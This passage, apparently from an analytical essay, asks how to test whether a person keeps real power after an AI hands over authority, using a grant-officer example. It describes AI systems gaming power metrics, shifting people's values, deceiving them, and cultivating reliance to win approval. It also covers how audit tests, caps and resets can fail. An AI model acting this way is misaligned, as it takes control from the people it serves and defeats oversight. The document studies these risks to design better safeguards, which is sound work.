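| First term | 44.5 | 70 | 13.3 |
| Second term | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Alice's local power | about 31 | between 56 and 57 | 0 |

The servants in the last column bring the real Alice pizza every night, so she eats better than under either other arrangement. But they would bring pizza no matter what she ordered, so the formula gives her no power.

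We can apply the same formula to the grant. Suppose an officer values her preferred project at 1 and the other at 0, and the board still confirms nine grants in ten. The studious Mara scores 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. Tom and Ines score 0 because their signatures don't depend on their values. The obliging Mara also scores 0. So we can use the formula to identify officers who lack power, but a score of 0 doesn't show whether a coin, a rule or the AI determined their choices.

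Harms draws $w$ from a fixed distribution, not from the values people are likely to have, because otherwise an AI could raise the average score by changing people's values without giving anyone a new option. Suppose 90% of officers favour barriers, and each acts on her own values. If we drew $w$ from the officers' real values, an officer who favours barriers would score only 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, because a random colleague's signature would usually serve her just as well. The average over all officers would be 0.162. An AI that scrambled their values until half favoured each project would raise that average to 0.45.

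A distribution fixed in advance removes this incentive. Harms's distribution gives more weight to simpler sets of values, which he admits is a somewhat arbitrary choice. He averages local power over the same distribution to get a person's overall power. He also holds the environment fixed while varying the values, to deal with an AI that uses one random number to set both its own aims and the person's values.

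### Keeping people's values as they were

Overall power no longer depends on what the person actually values, so an AI that maximises it has no reason to leave those values alone. Harms therefore multiplied the AI's effect on power by a second factor:

$$\text{score} = \text{empowerment} \times \text{similarity}$$

Empowerment is how much more power the person has than they would if the AI did nothing. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the probabilities of the person's values under the AI's conduct with their probabilities if the AI did nothing. One version he suggests is $e^{-K}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If officers would have divided evenly between the projects and the AI's conduct moves 90% of them to barriers, similarity falls to about 0.69. This deters the AI only weakly, because it would still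 raise its score if it could double people's empowerment by shifting their values this far.

The term also discourages harmless changes. Harms pointed out that it penalises an AI for discussing the history of philosophy with someone who changes their mind as a result, and might even lead the AI to make them unlearn what they learned. A commenter added that the AI couldn't protect people from anyone else's manipulation. If reading a newspaper would have made Mara stop caring about floods, an AI that shields her from it makes her values less like what they would have been without the AI. Harms agreed, and said the AI might end up manipulating her into no longer caring about floods, because the newspaper would have had that effect.

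People would also probably replace an AI that did nothing. If the replacement would have changed their values, the real AI has a reason to imitate those changes. Harms suggested comparing what the AI does only with what would happen if it froze for a moment, which would let it protect Mara at her request. But an AI that nudged her values over a year would change almost nothing in any one moment.

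None of this helps with the obliging Mara. The register changes what she signs and leaves her values alone, so similarity stays at 1.

### Why Harms withdrew the formula

In 2025 Harms reported that an AI maximising his measure of power would do terrible things. This happens because the formula subtracts its second term, so the AI can raise its score by making that term as low as possible.

Suppose an AI system can bring about one of three outcomes: barriers, a library or a ruined town. Half of people prefer the barriers and half prefer the library. Each person values their preferred project at 1, the other project at 0 and ruin at −1, and asks for the project they prefer. An obedient AI does whatever the person asks. A ruinous AI compares the request with the person's values. It carries out the request if the two conflict and ruins the town if they agree.

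| Values behind the request ($v$) | Values the AI reads ($w$) | Score of the obedient AI | Score of the ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Barriers | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Barriers | Library | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Library | Barriers | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Library | Library | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1 |

The ruinous AI scores twice as much. In the first and last rows, ruin appears in both terms and cancels out, so it doesn't lower the AI's score. In the middle rows, the AI gets credit for the gap between an obeyed request and a ruined town. But those rows are hypothetical, and real people usually ask for what they want, so almost every real request leads to ruin.

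$w$ contains no information about $v$, but an AI doesn't need to know someone's values to find an outcome that nearly everybody would hate. Harms had originally reasoned that this lack of information meant the AI could do little damage through the second term.

He considered two repairs. The first drops the subtraction, which in this example gives the obedient AI a score of 1 and the ruinous AI 0. He worries that when a request is unclear, the AI would then act on whatever typical values have in common, and might gather power for itself until the person clarified the request. The second keeps the subtraction but has the AI read a third, unrelated set of values in the second term. The obedient AI then scores 0.5 and the ruinous one 0.25.

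The second repair still rewards spite. For each request, the repaired formula favours the outcome whose value to the person most exceeds its average value to everybody. Suppose the AI could build the barriers on the only plot where a library could ever stand, and people who favour the library would value this at −1. Building there for everyone who asks for barriers would score 1 on those requests, compared with 0.5 for building elsewhere. Harms concluded that the formula was useful mainly as a warning.

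The results for Queen Alice's servants are still reasonable, but Harms had imagined ordinary servants, none of whom was trying to raise her score. An AI trained on the formula would in effect choose the servants, searching through arrangements that nobody had thought to check. Harms says other researchers who read the proposal also missed the flaw, though few had examined the mathematics closely. Even in 2024, he advised against training an AI on the formula and thought carefully chosen examples of good conduct would work better.

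The dependence score has the same weakness. An AI rewarded for lowering it could persuade Mara to make her choices by tossing a coin. Rewarding responsiveness as well would rule out the coin, but the AI might find another arrangement that satisfies both measures and that nobody wants. It seems safer for an auditor to use the two scores as checks and leave them out of the AI's objective.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

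Another approach measures a person's power by the goals they could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define it as:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g p_g^{\,2}$$

Here $p_g$ is the chance that goal $g$ comes about if it is what the person wants, given how the AI will actually behave and how people really choose, with their habits and mistakes. Squaring gives reliable outcomes more weight than gambles. (The exponent can be any number above 1, and they use 2 in their experiments.)

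Suppose the board confirms everything and Mara has two possible goals, barriers and a library. The studious Mara can reach either, so her power is $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. Tom reaches whichever goal he wants half the time, so his power is $\log_2(0.25+0.25) = -1$ bit. If the barriers application arrived first, Ines can reach only one of the goals, so her power is $\log_2(1+0) = 0$ bits. An AI that maximises this measure has good reason to protect the link between people's goals and their choices. For example, it won't offer someone a menu so long that they often pick the wrong item.

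In their August 2026 paper on a fair objective for AI systems, Heitzig and Potham derive the same kind of formula from explicit axioms. The 2025 version uses one model of human behaviour, in which people expect the worst from the AI unless it has committed to something better. The 2026 version allows any model that predicts what a person does from their goal and the state of the world. The AI's past behaviour can affect people's choices only by changing that state.

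Both measures could reveal that something is wrong, but neither would reveal that Mara's choices follow the AI. The register is part of the state of the world, so an accurate model would predict that the obliging Mara signs for barriers whatever her goal is. Her power would then be 0 bits, the same as Ines's. The 2026 paper suggests that when one outcome is certain whatever the person does, 0 bits could mean that neither the person nor "nature" has any power. That interpretation fits Ines's case, but it leaves out the AI, whose preference determines what the obliging Mara signs.

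Changing the AI's preference wouldn't reveal this in her total power either. Her chances of reaching her two possible goals are 1 and 0 when the register lists barriers, and 0 and 1 when it lists the library. Her power is 0 bits in both cases, so an evaluator would need to compare the chances for each goal. If the model included the false assumption that she acts on her own goals, even those chances would look normal, and she would appear to have a full bit of power.

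The same problem arises when the AI influences only some of a person's choices. Suppose two officers each act on their own values half the time. The rest of the time, the first follows the AI, which currently favours barriers, and the second signs for barriers out of habit. Each is certain to get barriers if she wants them and has an even chance of getting a library if she wants one, so both have about 0.32 bits. Retraining the AI to favour the library would change only the first officer's choices.

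Both papers also fail to rule out deception. In an example from 2025, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose. So if each predicts the other correctly, one cooperates and the other takes advantage by refusing.

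The AI's objective gives extra weight to the person with less power, so it favours the outcome in which both have a 3/4 chance. The AI can bring this about by making each person falsely believe that the other will refuse. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such lies by penalizing the difference between people's beliefs about each other and the AI's own predictions.

Their simulation was more encouraging. In all five training runs, an AI in a small grid world learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way of a simulated person, though it had no information about that person's goal. But the researchers had trained the simulated person to pursue their own goals, so the experiment couldn't show how the measure would score someone who follows the AI.

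### Whose power is it?

An evaluator therefore needs to vary the person's values and the AI's preferences separately. It also matters which of the person's values are varied. The obliging Mara follows the register because she likes her work to go smoothly, and she would probably stop checking it if she stopped caring about that. Her choices do depend on her values in a broad sense. But she was given power over grants, so the relevant values are her views about what the town should get, and changing those would not change what she signs.

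Some choices depend on both the person and the AI. For example, an officer named Priya signs for the library if she and the AI both favour it, and for barriers otherwise. Her responsiveness is 1 when the AI favours the library and 0 when it favours barriers.

| | The use does not change with the AI's preferences | The use changes with the AI's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The use changes with the person's values | The studious Mara: the power is hers. | Priya: she and the AI share the power. |
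| The use does not change with the person's values | Tom with his coin and Ines with her rule: the power belongs to neither the officer nor the AI. | The obliging Mara: the power is the AI's. A contrarian also belongs here, although her choices go against the AI. |

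## Influence that the AI holds but does not use

Suppose the AI system gave Mara its signing authority in March but kept administrator access to the grants database, so it can change any signed form before the board sees it. In April the system favours flood barriers. Mara signs for barriers because of the flood maps, and the system leaves her form alone. If she had signed for the library, the system would have changed the form to barriers.

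The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case with this structure in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and steps in only if Jones is going to choose something else. He would then use whatever works, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Black can predict the decision because Jones's face twitches before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

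Frankfurt used the case to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he deserves the same praise or blame as if Black had been absent, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what he did. Frankfurt also accepted that Jones's action was "not up to him". Both points apply to Mara. She deserves credit for choosing barriers on the evidence, but she had no power to fund a library. An auditor who looked only at what happened would find that she had good reasons and that the AI did not interfere, so the independence test also has to cover what would have happened if she had preferred a library.

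In the database case, Mara's dependence score changes with what we count as her later use, $H$. If $H$ is her signature, the score is 0, because the signature would be the same whatever the system wanted. If $H$ is the grant that reaches the board in her name, the score is 1, because a system that favoured the library would have changed her form. $H$ should be the grant, because the handover was meant to give her power over grants.

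Frankfurt's paper also describes a threat made after someone has already decided to do what it demands. Suppose Mara has decided to sign for barriers, and the AI system then threatens to report an error in her expenses unless she does. If it favoured the library, it would threaten to report the error unless she signed for that instead. If Mara is stubborn and would ignore either threat, her score is 0. If, like a more ordinary person, she would give in to a threat that went against her decision, her score is 1, even though the threat she received made no difference to what she signed.

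### When the AI can block only one option

A more limited power is harder to detect. Suppose the AI system can't rewrite forms but can cancel library grants, and the money from canceled grants goes to barriers.

| Mara's own choice | The AI favours | Result if the AI can rewrite any form | Result if the AI can only cancel libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Barriers | Barriers | Barriers |
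| Barriers | Library | Library | Barriers |
| Library | Barriers | Barriers | Barriers |
| Library | Library | Library | Library |

Mara wants barriers, so only the top two rows describe her as she is now. Those rows match in the last column, so she passes the test even though the AI could stop her from funding a library. Her dependence on the AI appears only in the bottom two rows, where she has changed her mind. An evaluator therefore has to vary the AI's preferences under each set of values that Mara might come to hold. The formal definition of counterfactual independence covers all circumstances that can arise, but the evaluator has to include a change of mind among them.

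### Freedom that does not depend on goodwill

Political philosophers have long debated whether unused power makes people unfree. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, argues that it does, and traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on a master's will no matter how much the master allowed. On his account, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent *dominates* a person's choice if it can interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. For example, if an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak, she speaks with the employer's permission and lacks what Pettit calls freedom as *non-domination*.

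*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) matches the table above in requiring that a person's protection hold even if her own preference or the powerful agent's preference changes, so a kindly master does not provide it. Since complete protection is impossible, the paper suggests an "eyeball test", by which people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to those others' power to interfere.

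Some interference is not domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates Pettit's view with a drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at a day's notice. The friend restricts the drinker's choices, but on the drinker's own terms. Similarly, Mara could tell the AI system to hold each grant for a day in case she reconsiders. The delay would follow her instruction rather than the system's aims, so it would not raise her dependence score.

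List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, defend a view between Pettit's and the liberal view that freedom is the absence of interference. They agree with Pettit that constraints must be robustly absent, meaning absent across a range of nearby possibilities as well as the actual one. But unlike his, their definition is not moralized, so a justified constraint still reduces freedom. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that an obstacle counts for List and Valentini if it calls for a justification, even when a good one is available. It isn't always obvious which obstacles should count. *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) gives the example of a manager who hints that an employee should wash his car every weekend to get a promotion.

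The foundation's board refuses one grant in ten. By List and Valentini's definition, this leaves Mara less free, even if every refusal is legitimate. On Pettit's view, the board doesn't dominate her if its veto is under suitable control. The independence test, despite its similar name to List and Valentini's "freedom as independence", covers only independence from the AI's preferences. The board's refusals don't vary with those preferences, so the veto doesn't affect the test's result.

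The obliging Mara raises a problem for both accounts of freedom. Nobody removes, misrepresents or threatens any of her options, and she follows the register for her own convenience. Pettit notes that people sometimes defer to someone because they want that person's affection or patronage, and he doesn't count this as domination. She may therefore be free in his sense and still fail the independence test. That kind of freedom might satisfy someone concerned only with Mara's liberty, but not a designer who wants to know whether the AI still decides which grants the foundation makes.

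### Does everyone dominate everyone?

Simpson argues that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together stop him from doing what he wants. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the goodwill of both kind masters. Simpson argues that he is no freer if all three are kind, since two of them could still change their minds and stop him, and he would still be wise to keep them happy. Everybody lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces, and Pettit doesn't accept those people's good character as protection. Citizens who are strong enough together to restrain their government are also strong enough to overpower any one citizen.

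The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a similar argument in a 2023 book that Pettit discusses. He suggests that a person would plausibly suffer interference if everyone else turned against them. He thinks subordination, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy, is the more serious wrong. This idea has limited use for AI because Kolodny holds that only natural persons can subordinate anyone. On his view, an AI system could control all of Mara's grants without subordinating her, although the people who run it might subordinate her.

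Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could coordinate don't yet have the power that coordinating would give them. Suppose two strangers would each like to attack a woman who jogs through a park, but could succeed only together. They can't attack her until each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan, such as where to meet. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the segregated American South might all know that they would back anyone who told a black customer to leave. They need only the wish to act, so they already dominate him. Pettit's 2026 paper generalizes the distinction. An existing agent dominates if it is possible *for* that agent to interfere, whereas the possibility *that* such an agent will come to exist is only a risk, which matters in proportion to its probability.

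This reply seems right about the strangers in the park but less convincing about the three kind masters. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave could have good reason to fear masters who might easily agree on a plan, but deny that they already dominate him.

Pettit's distinction is useful for handovers because it separates a power the AI system has now, such as working access to the database, from a risk, such as the chance that it will one day obtain a password. Simpson's objection is also weaker against the independence test, because the test changes only one agent's preferences. The test resembles one that Simpson takes from Kolodny, in which we change one agent's will, hold all the others fixed and see whether that agent gets its way.

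The objection applies again if the foundation runs several copies of the same AI model. Suppose any two copies could alter a form together. A single update might give all of them the same new aim, and copies that exchange messages could agree on a plan more easily than strangers in a park. An evaluator should therefore change all the copies' aims at once.

### How much probability matters

Carter and Shnayderman defend the liberal view of freedom. They point out that, besides actual interference, liberals count possible interference, weighted by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. A slave who stays safe by flattering her master has few courses of action open to her, so she has little freedom on the liberal view too. They cite the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who argues that whether anyone acquires oppressive power is always a matter of probability. Kramer adds that the best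 way to stop people from using such power is usually to stop them from accumulating it, so the two sides will often support the same policies.

Their main example against List and Valentini is Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. She is very unlikely to do it, but she could do it as easily as a slave owner could interfere with a slave. If the mere possibility of constraint removes freedom, Mark is as unfree as the slave. Counting only nearby possibilities doesn't avoid this conclusion. The stabbing is improbable but still nearby, since his wife would only have to decide to do it.

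They make a related point about the US Patriot Act, which gave the government wide powers. On List and Valentini's view, the Act reduces the freedom of a Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota as much as that of a Muslim student from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics. Moen (2023) also concludes in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that freedom as independence is impossible. He thinks Pettit's version might be possible but is too vague about protection for a definite verdict.

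List and Valentini could reply that freedom comes in degrees, or that only legally permitted interference should count. Carter and Shnayderman answer the first reply by arguing that Mark and the slave are equally exposed at any degree of robustness, and the second by pointing out that the law permits plenty of minor interference, such as a neighbour mowing the lawn during Mark's nap. Pettit has a better answer, which is that Mark's wife could not stab him without facing punishment, whereas an owner could interfere with a slave at will. Carter and Shnayderman accept this difference but think that a possible stabbing should count as a source of unfreedom even if the law would punish it.

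Lovett and Pettit give probability a more limited role. They want interference to be improbable under every preference the powerful agent might have, no matter how likely that preference is. The dependence score also takes no account of how likely each AI preference is.

Suppose Mara favours barriers and there is a 1% chance that the AI system will come to favour the library. If the AI can rewrite any form, her score is 1. If a lock on the database stops 95% of its attempts, her score falls to 0.05. Weighting by probability in the liberal way would give a 1% chance of a changed grant without the lock and a 0.05% chance with it. The weighted figure would also fall if the designers did nothing to the database but became more confident that the AI would keep favouring barriers.

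An evaluator could usefully report both figures. But the weighted figure depends on a forecast of the AI's aims, and people who could trust such a forecast would have less need for an own-power penalty.

### Which of the AI's preferences should count

Nearly everyone would fail the test if every conceivable preference counted. If only likely preferences counted, a well-meaning system with full access to the database would pass, as would a kind master.

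Pettit's distinction suggests a compromise. An evaluator could keep the AI system's abilities fixed and vary its aims among those it could acquire by existing routes, such as retraining, new instructions, learning from its work or someone taking over its account. The evaluator would count these aims regardless of how likely they were, but would exclude any that only a very different system could have.

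This rule leaves many cases unclear, because nobody knows the full range of aims that retraining could produce. It also covers some alarming aims, such as emptying the foundation's accounts, to which Mara would sensibly react. An evaluator could exclude these by considering only aims that concern which projects get funded. But this would leave out an AI system that had a different aim, such as getting good ratings from its users, and gained influence over grants while pursuing it.

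### An adviser that can only talk

Suppose the technical staff remove the AI system's access to the database, so that it can only give Mara advice. Oberman modelled how an adviser of this kind could gain influence over time. At round $t$, a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the person's behaviour follows the advice. Let $x_t$ be the state of the world, $m_t$ the adviser's message, $P_0$ the probabilities of what happens next if the person acts as they would have done anyway, and $P_m$ the probabilities if they do what the message recommends. Then:

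$$x_{t+1} \sim (1-\varepsilon_t)\,P_0(\cdot \mid x_t) + \varepsilon_t\,P_m(\cdot \mid x_t, m_t)$$

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-d)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

The first equation mixes the two kinds of behaviour in proportion to the person's reliance. In the second, reliance fades at rate $d$ and grows by an amount $\eta$ that depends on the message. Flattering messages, for instance, build more reliance than plain ones. Growth slows as reliance increases because less of the person's behaviour is left to influence. With $\eta$ = 0.1 and no fading, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19. With the same $\eta$ and $d$ = 0.05, it eventually settles at two thirds.

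Oberman's example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the route alone, though the driver's goals haven't changed.

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can *guarantee* whatever the adviser says. For a goal $u$, this is:

$$G_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

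Here $\pi$ is the person's own plan, $\sigma$ is the adviser's way of choosing messages, and $V$ is the total score on goal $u$, with later rounds counting for less. The person picks the plan that does best against the worst possible messages. Oberman deliberately assumes the worst case to quantify Pettit's idea of non-domination.

The paper proves that greater reliance never raises this guaranteed value, whatever the person's goal. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Without this assumption, more reliance could limit the adviser. For example, an adviser that could only say "library" but wanted barriers would do better if Mara ignored it.

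Oberman also considers a case like the kindly master's, in which a benevolent adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person gets everything they want, but in Oberman's simplest example, they can guarantee only half of it if half their behaviour follows the advice.

We can calculate the dependence score from the model. Suppose the adviser always recommends the project it favours, and Mara's own choice is always barriers. If the adviser came to favour the library, a share $\varepsilon$ of her grants would go to libraries, so her score for a single grant is $\varepsilon$. If reliance stays at 5% over nine grants, the chance that at least one would differ is $1 - 0.95^9$, so her score for the whole series is about 0.37.

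### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An adviser can have a reason to build reliance even if it has no views about grants. Oberman's adviser receives approval from the user for each message. It can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or it can *cultivate* reliance with a message that is more engaging but slightly less useful. Cultivating reliance immediately lowers its approval by $c$. But users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so reliance adds $\alpha\varepsilon$ to its approval in each round.

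Each round counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so a higher $\gamma$ means that the adviser takes more account of the future. If reliance doesn't fade, cultivating pays only if $\gamma$ is above a threshold $\gamma^*$, and it stops paying once reliance reaches $\hat\varepsilon$:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c}, \qquad \hat{\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\,\eta\,\gamma}$$

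In the worked example, the user repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. On their own they would always choose the hard task, but the helpful and cultivating messages both steer them towards the easy one. With $\alpha$ = 1, $c$ = 0.1 and $\eta$ = 0.01, the threshold $\gamma^*$ is about 0.91. Oberman sets $\gamma$ above this, at 0.95, so cultivating is worthwhile if the relationship lasts long enough.

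If the adviser sends one cultivating message in the first round, it loses 0.1 in approval and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to every later round before discounting. After discounting, these gains total about 0.097 over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session, which is less than the loss, and about 0.102 over the 15 later rounds of a 16-round session, which is more. The best policy therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

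The change at 16 rounds is small because the adviser would send only one cultivating message and reliance would reach 1%. But if the relationship has no end, the best policy is to cultivate for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of the advice. With $\gamma$ = 0.995, reliance would reach about 95%.

This makes it hard to certify an adviser as safe at the start. Suppose the technical staff check in March that Mara ignores the advice, and set a rule that no message may shift her behaviour by more than her current reliance. The rule can never block a message, because a message can affect only the share of her behaviour that follows advice, and the limit rises with that share.

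Oberman proves a more general result for the worked example. For any starting level of reliance below 100%, and any promise that the person will lose less than some fixed share of their guaranteed value, a high enough $\gamma$ will lead the best adviser policy to break the promise. So a check made once, without considering how long the relationship will last, can't rule out an almost total loss, though this doesn't mean that people lose a lot in every case.

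### What caps and resets can do

Oberman compares two safeguards that act after the start. A *cap* holds reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. This limits how much guaranteed value the person can lose through reliance, to at most:

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\bar\varepsilon$ is the cap. This general limit can be very loose. With $\gamma$ = 0.95 and a 5% cap, the limit is 20, which is also the most a person could gain over the whole relationship if each round is worth at most 1. In the worked example the limit is much tighter, and the user loses at most 5% of each round's value. But the adviser still has an incentive to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

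A *reset* wipes the AI system's memory of the relationship after a fixed number of rounds. In the worked example, a reset every 15 rounds removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, because the adviser never has time to regain what it gives up by cultivating. But it doesn't limit how much reliance can build up within a session. If each message could close 20% of the remaining gap to full reliance, reliance could reach about 96% in the last of 15 rounds. A reset also doesn't erase Mara's habits. Oberman allows for this with a level of reliance that remains after each reset, but the result about incentives assumes that this level is zero.

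Neither safeguard undoes what the adviser has already caused. Oberman's example has a good state of the world and a bad state that nobody can leave. Suppose the town owns the only plot where a library could stand, and the adviser keeps recommending that Mara approve the sale of the plot. With reliance capped at 5%, the chance that the town still owns it after 50 rounds is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, and resets would only delay the sale.

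People can also lose skills they stop using. If Mara forgets how to read a flood map, neither a cap nor a reset will bring the skill back. A cap also limits good advice as much as bad, and a reset erases useful memory. The people who enforce a cap may come to rely on the same adviser.

### What the model leaves out

The person in Oberman's model either does what the advice recommends or acts as if they hadn't read it. Real people often learn something from advice without following it. For example, a driver told to turn left might work out that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who can use messages this way can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so the model may overstate the loss. Whether more reliance always reduces this person's power is still open.

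The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants. Persuasion could change Mara's goals and still leave her free to act on them. The model treats reliance as a single number, although someone might trust an adviser about budgets but not about floods, and that number grows in the same way whether the advice is good or bad. The figures of 15 and 16 rounds come from chosen settings, so the foundation can't use them to decide how long Mara's sessions should be. It would need to measure how reliance grows in real conversations.

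Even so, the model shows how someone could pass the independence test at the handover and fail it later. Mara might ignore all advice in March and score 0. With the worked example's settings, after 64 rounds she could be following 47% of the advice from an adviser that wanted only good ratings. If retraining then made the adviser favour libraries, it could use that influence immediately. The foundation therefore has to maintain her independence for as long as she holds the authority, by repeating the test and setting limits on her reliance that the AI can't change.

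## Correlation without control

An auditor who has to repeat the test every few months will want an easy way to do it, such as checking the foundation's existing file on every grant, which shows the project the AI system favoured at the time and the one the officer signed for. But a correlation between the two doesn't establish that the system influences the officer. Mara could nearly always sign for what the system favours, for years, without it having any effect on her, and the system can also affect an officer whose choices show no correlation with its preferences.

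### A flood report that reaches both of them

Suppose a flood report arrives before each grant, and half of these reports are bad. After a bad report, the AI system wants barriers with probability 0.9, and so does Mara. After a good report, the probability is 0.1 for the system and 0.2 for Mara. Neither pays any attention to the other. A thousand grants would then look like this on average:

| | Grants | Mara chooses barriers | Share |
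|---|---|---|---|
| Bad report, AI wants barriers | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Bad report, AI wants the library | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Good report, AI wants barriers | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Good report, AI wants the library | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| All grants where the AI wants barriers | 500 | 415 | 83% |
| All grants where the AI wants the library | 500 | 135 | 27% |

The difference between 83% and 27% looks like strong influence. It arises because the report is usually bad when the AI system wants barriers, and a bad report moves Mara as well:

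$$P(H=\text{barriers} \mid A=\text{barriers}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$$

$$P(H=\text{barriers} \mid A=\text{library}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

Now suppose the technical staff set the AI's preference by hand before each grant, using a coin toss. The coin has no connection with the weather, so half the reports are bad whichever preference it selects:

$$P(H=\text{barriers} \mid do(A=a)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55 \quad \text{for either } a$$

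Mara chooses barriers 55% of the time under both settings, so her dependence score is 0.

The auditor could have reached the same answer from the files by comparing only grants that followed the same kind of report, as in the first four rows. This requires some luck, because if the AI system had wanted barriers after every bad report, the second row would be empty, leaving nothing to compare. The auditor also has to know about every important shared cause, including any missing from the files, such as a story in the town newspaper. And the comparison would be a mistake if the AI system wrote the flood reports, because its preferences might then influence Mara through them.

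A shared cause can also hide influence. Suppose the AI system prefers to build when the river is low and builders are cheap, so it wants barriers nine times in ten after a good report and one time in ten after a bad one. Another officer, Ruth, leans towards barriers after bad reports, but she also leans towards whatever the system wants:

| Ruth's chance of choosing barriers | AI wants barriers | AI wants the library |
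|---|---|---|
| After a bad report | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| After a good report | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| In the files overall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| When staff set the AI's preference | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the files, the report and the AI system influence her in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel exactly. An auditor would find no correlation, although her dependence score is 0.4.

### When the AI system follows Mara

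Designers often want an AI system to learn what people want. Suppose the foundation's system studies Mara's notes before each grant, works out which project she has settled on, and adopts that project as its own aim. It gets this right 95% of the time, and she settles on barriers for 60% of grants. In the files, she chooses barriers 97% of the time when the system's aim is barriers and 7% when its aim is the library. This correlation is much stronger than the one the flood report produced, but it comes entirely from Mara's influence on the AI. If the staff set the system's aim by hand, she chooses barriers 60% of the time whichever aim they set.

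The counterfactual version of the test gives the same answer only if we read it carefully. Suppose someone asks what Mara would have done if the AI system had wanted the library. They might reason that the system gets its aims from her, so it would have wanted the library only if she had, and then she would have signed for the library. They would conclude that her choice depends on what the system wants.

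Philosophers call this *backtracking*, because it reasons from the changed event back to what must have caused it. In the flood report case, if the AI system wants the library, the report was probably good, and Mara would therefore choose barriers 27% of the time. This is the same figure as in the files, so backtracking loses the difference between correlation and influence that the counterfactual was meant to capture. It would also penalise the system for learning well. If the system read Mara's notes correctly only 75% of the time, the gap in the files would shrink from 89 percentage points to 48, and she would look more independent.

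So the counterfactual has to change the AI's preference while leaving Mara's own wishes, and everything else that came before, as they were. This situation could arise even with an AI that learns from Mara, because new instructions, faulty retraining or an intruder could make it want something she doesn't. The test is meant to find out what she would do if that happened.

If the system learns, the staff also have to suspend its learning for as long as the trial lasts. Otherwise, after they set its aim to the library, it will read Mara's notes and go back to barriers, and they will be testing a preference it no longer has.

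Influence can also run in both directions at different times. Suppose Mara decides on barriers in January and the AI system adopts her aim in March. By April she has stopped reading flood maps and just checks the register. She signs for barriers, which were her idea, but she would have signed for the library if someone had set the system's aim to that in March. She rightly fails the test, because having chosen the aim first doesn't protect her if the system's aim changes.

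Dates in the files can mislead an auditor. Dahl required that an exercise of power come before the response to it, and used an imaginary company to illustrate the difficulty of establishing that order. The company's top officials comply as soon as the president announces a policy, but the head of sales had suggested every one of those policies to the president beforehand. Similarly, the register might list barriers on Monday and Mara might sign for them on Friday, although she had decided the week before and the system had read her notes over the weekend. An auditor would need to know when she decided, which the form doesn't record.

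### Chameleons in the Senate

Dahl met the same problem in real data. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over foreign policy and tax votes between 1946 and 1954. They compared senators in pairs by how much more often the Senate passed a measure when each senator voted for it than when that senator voted against it. They had no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they used the vote itself as evidence of each senator's earlier position.

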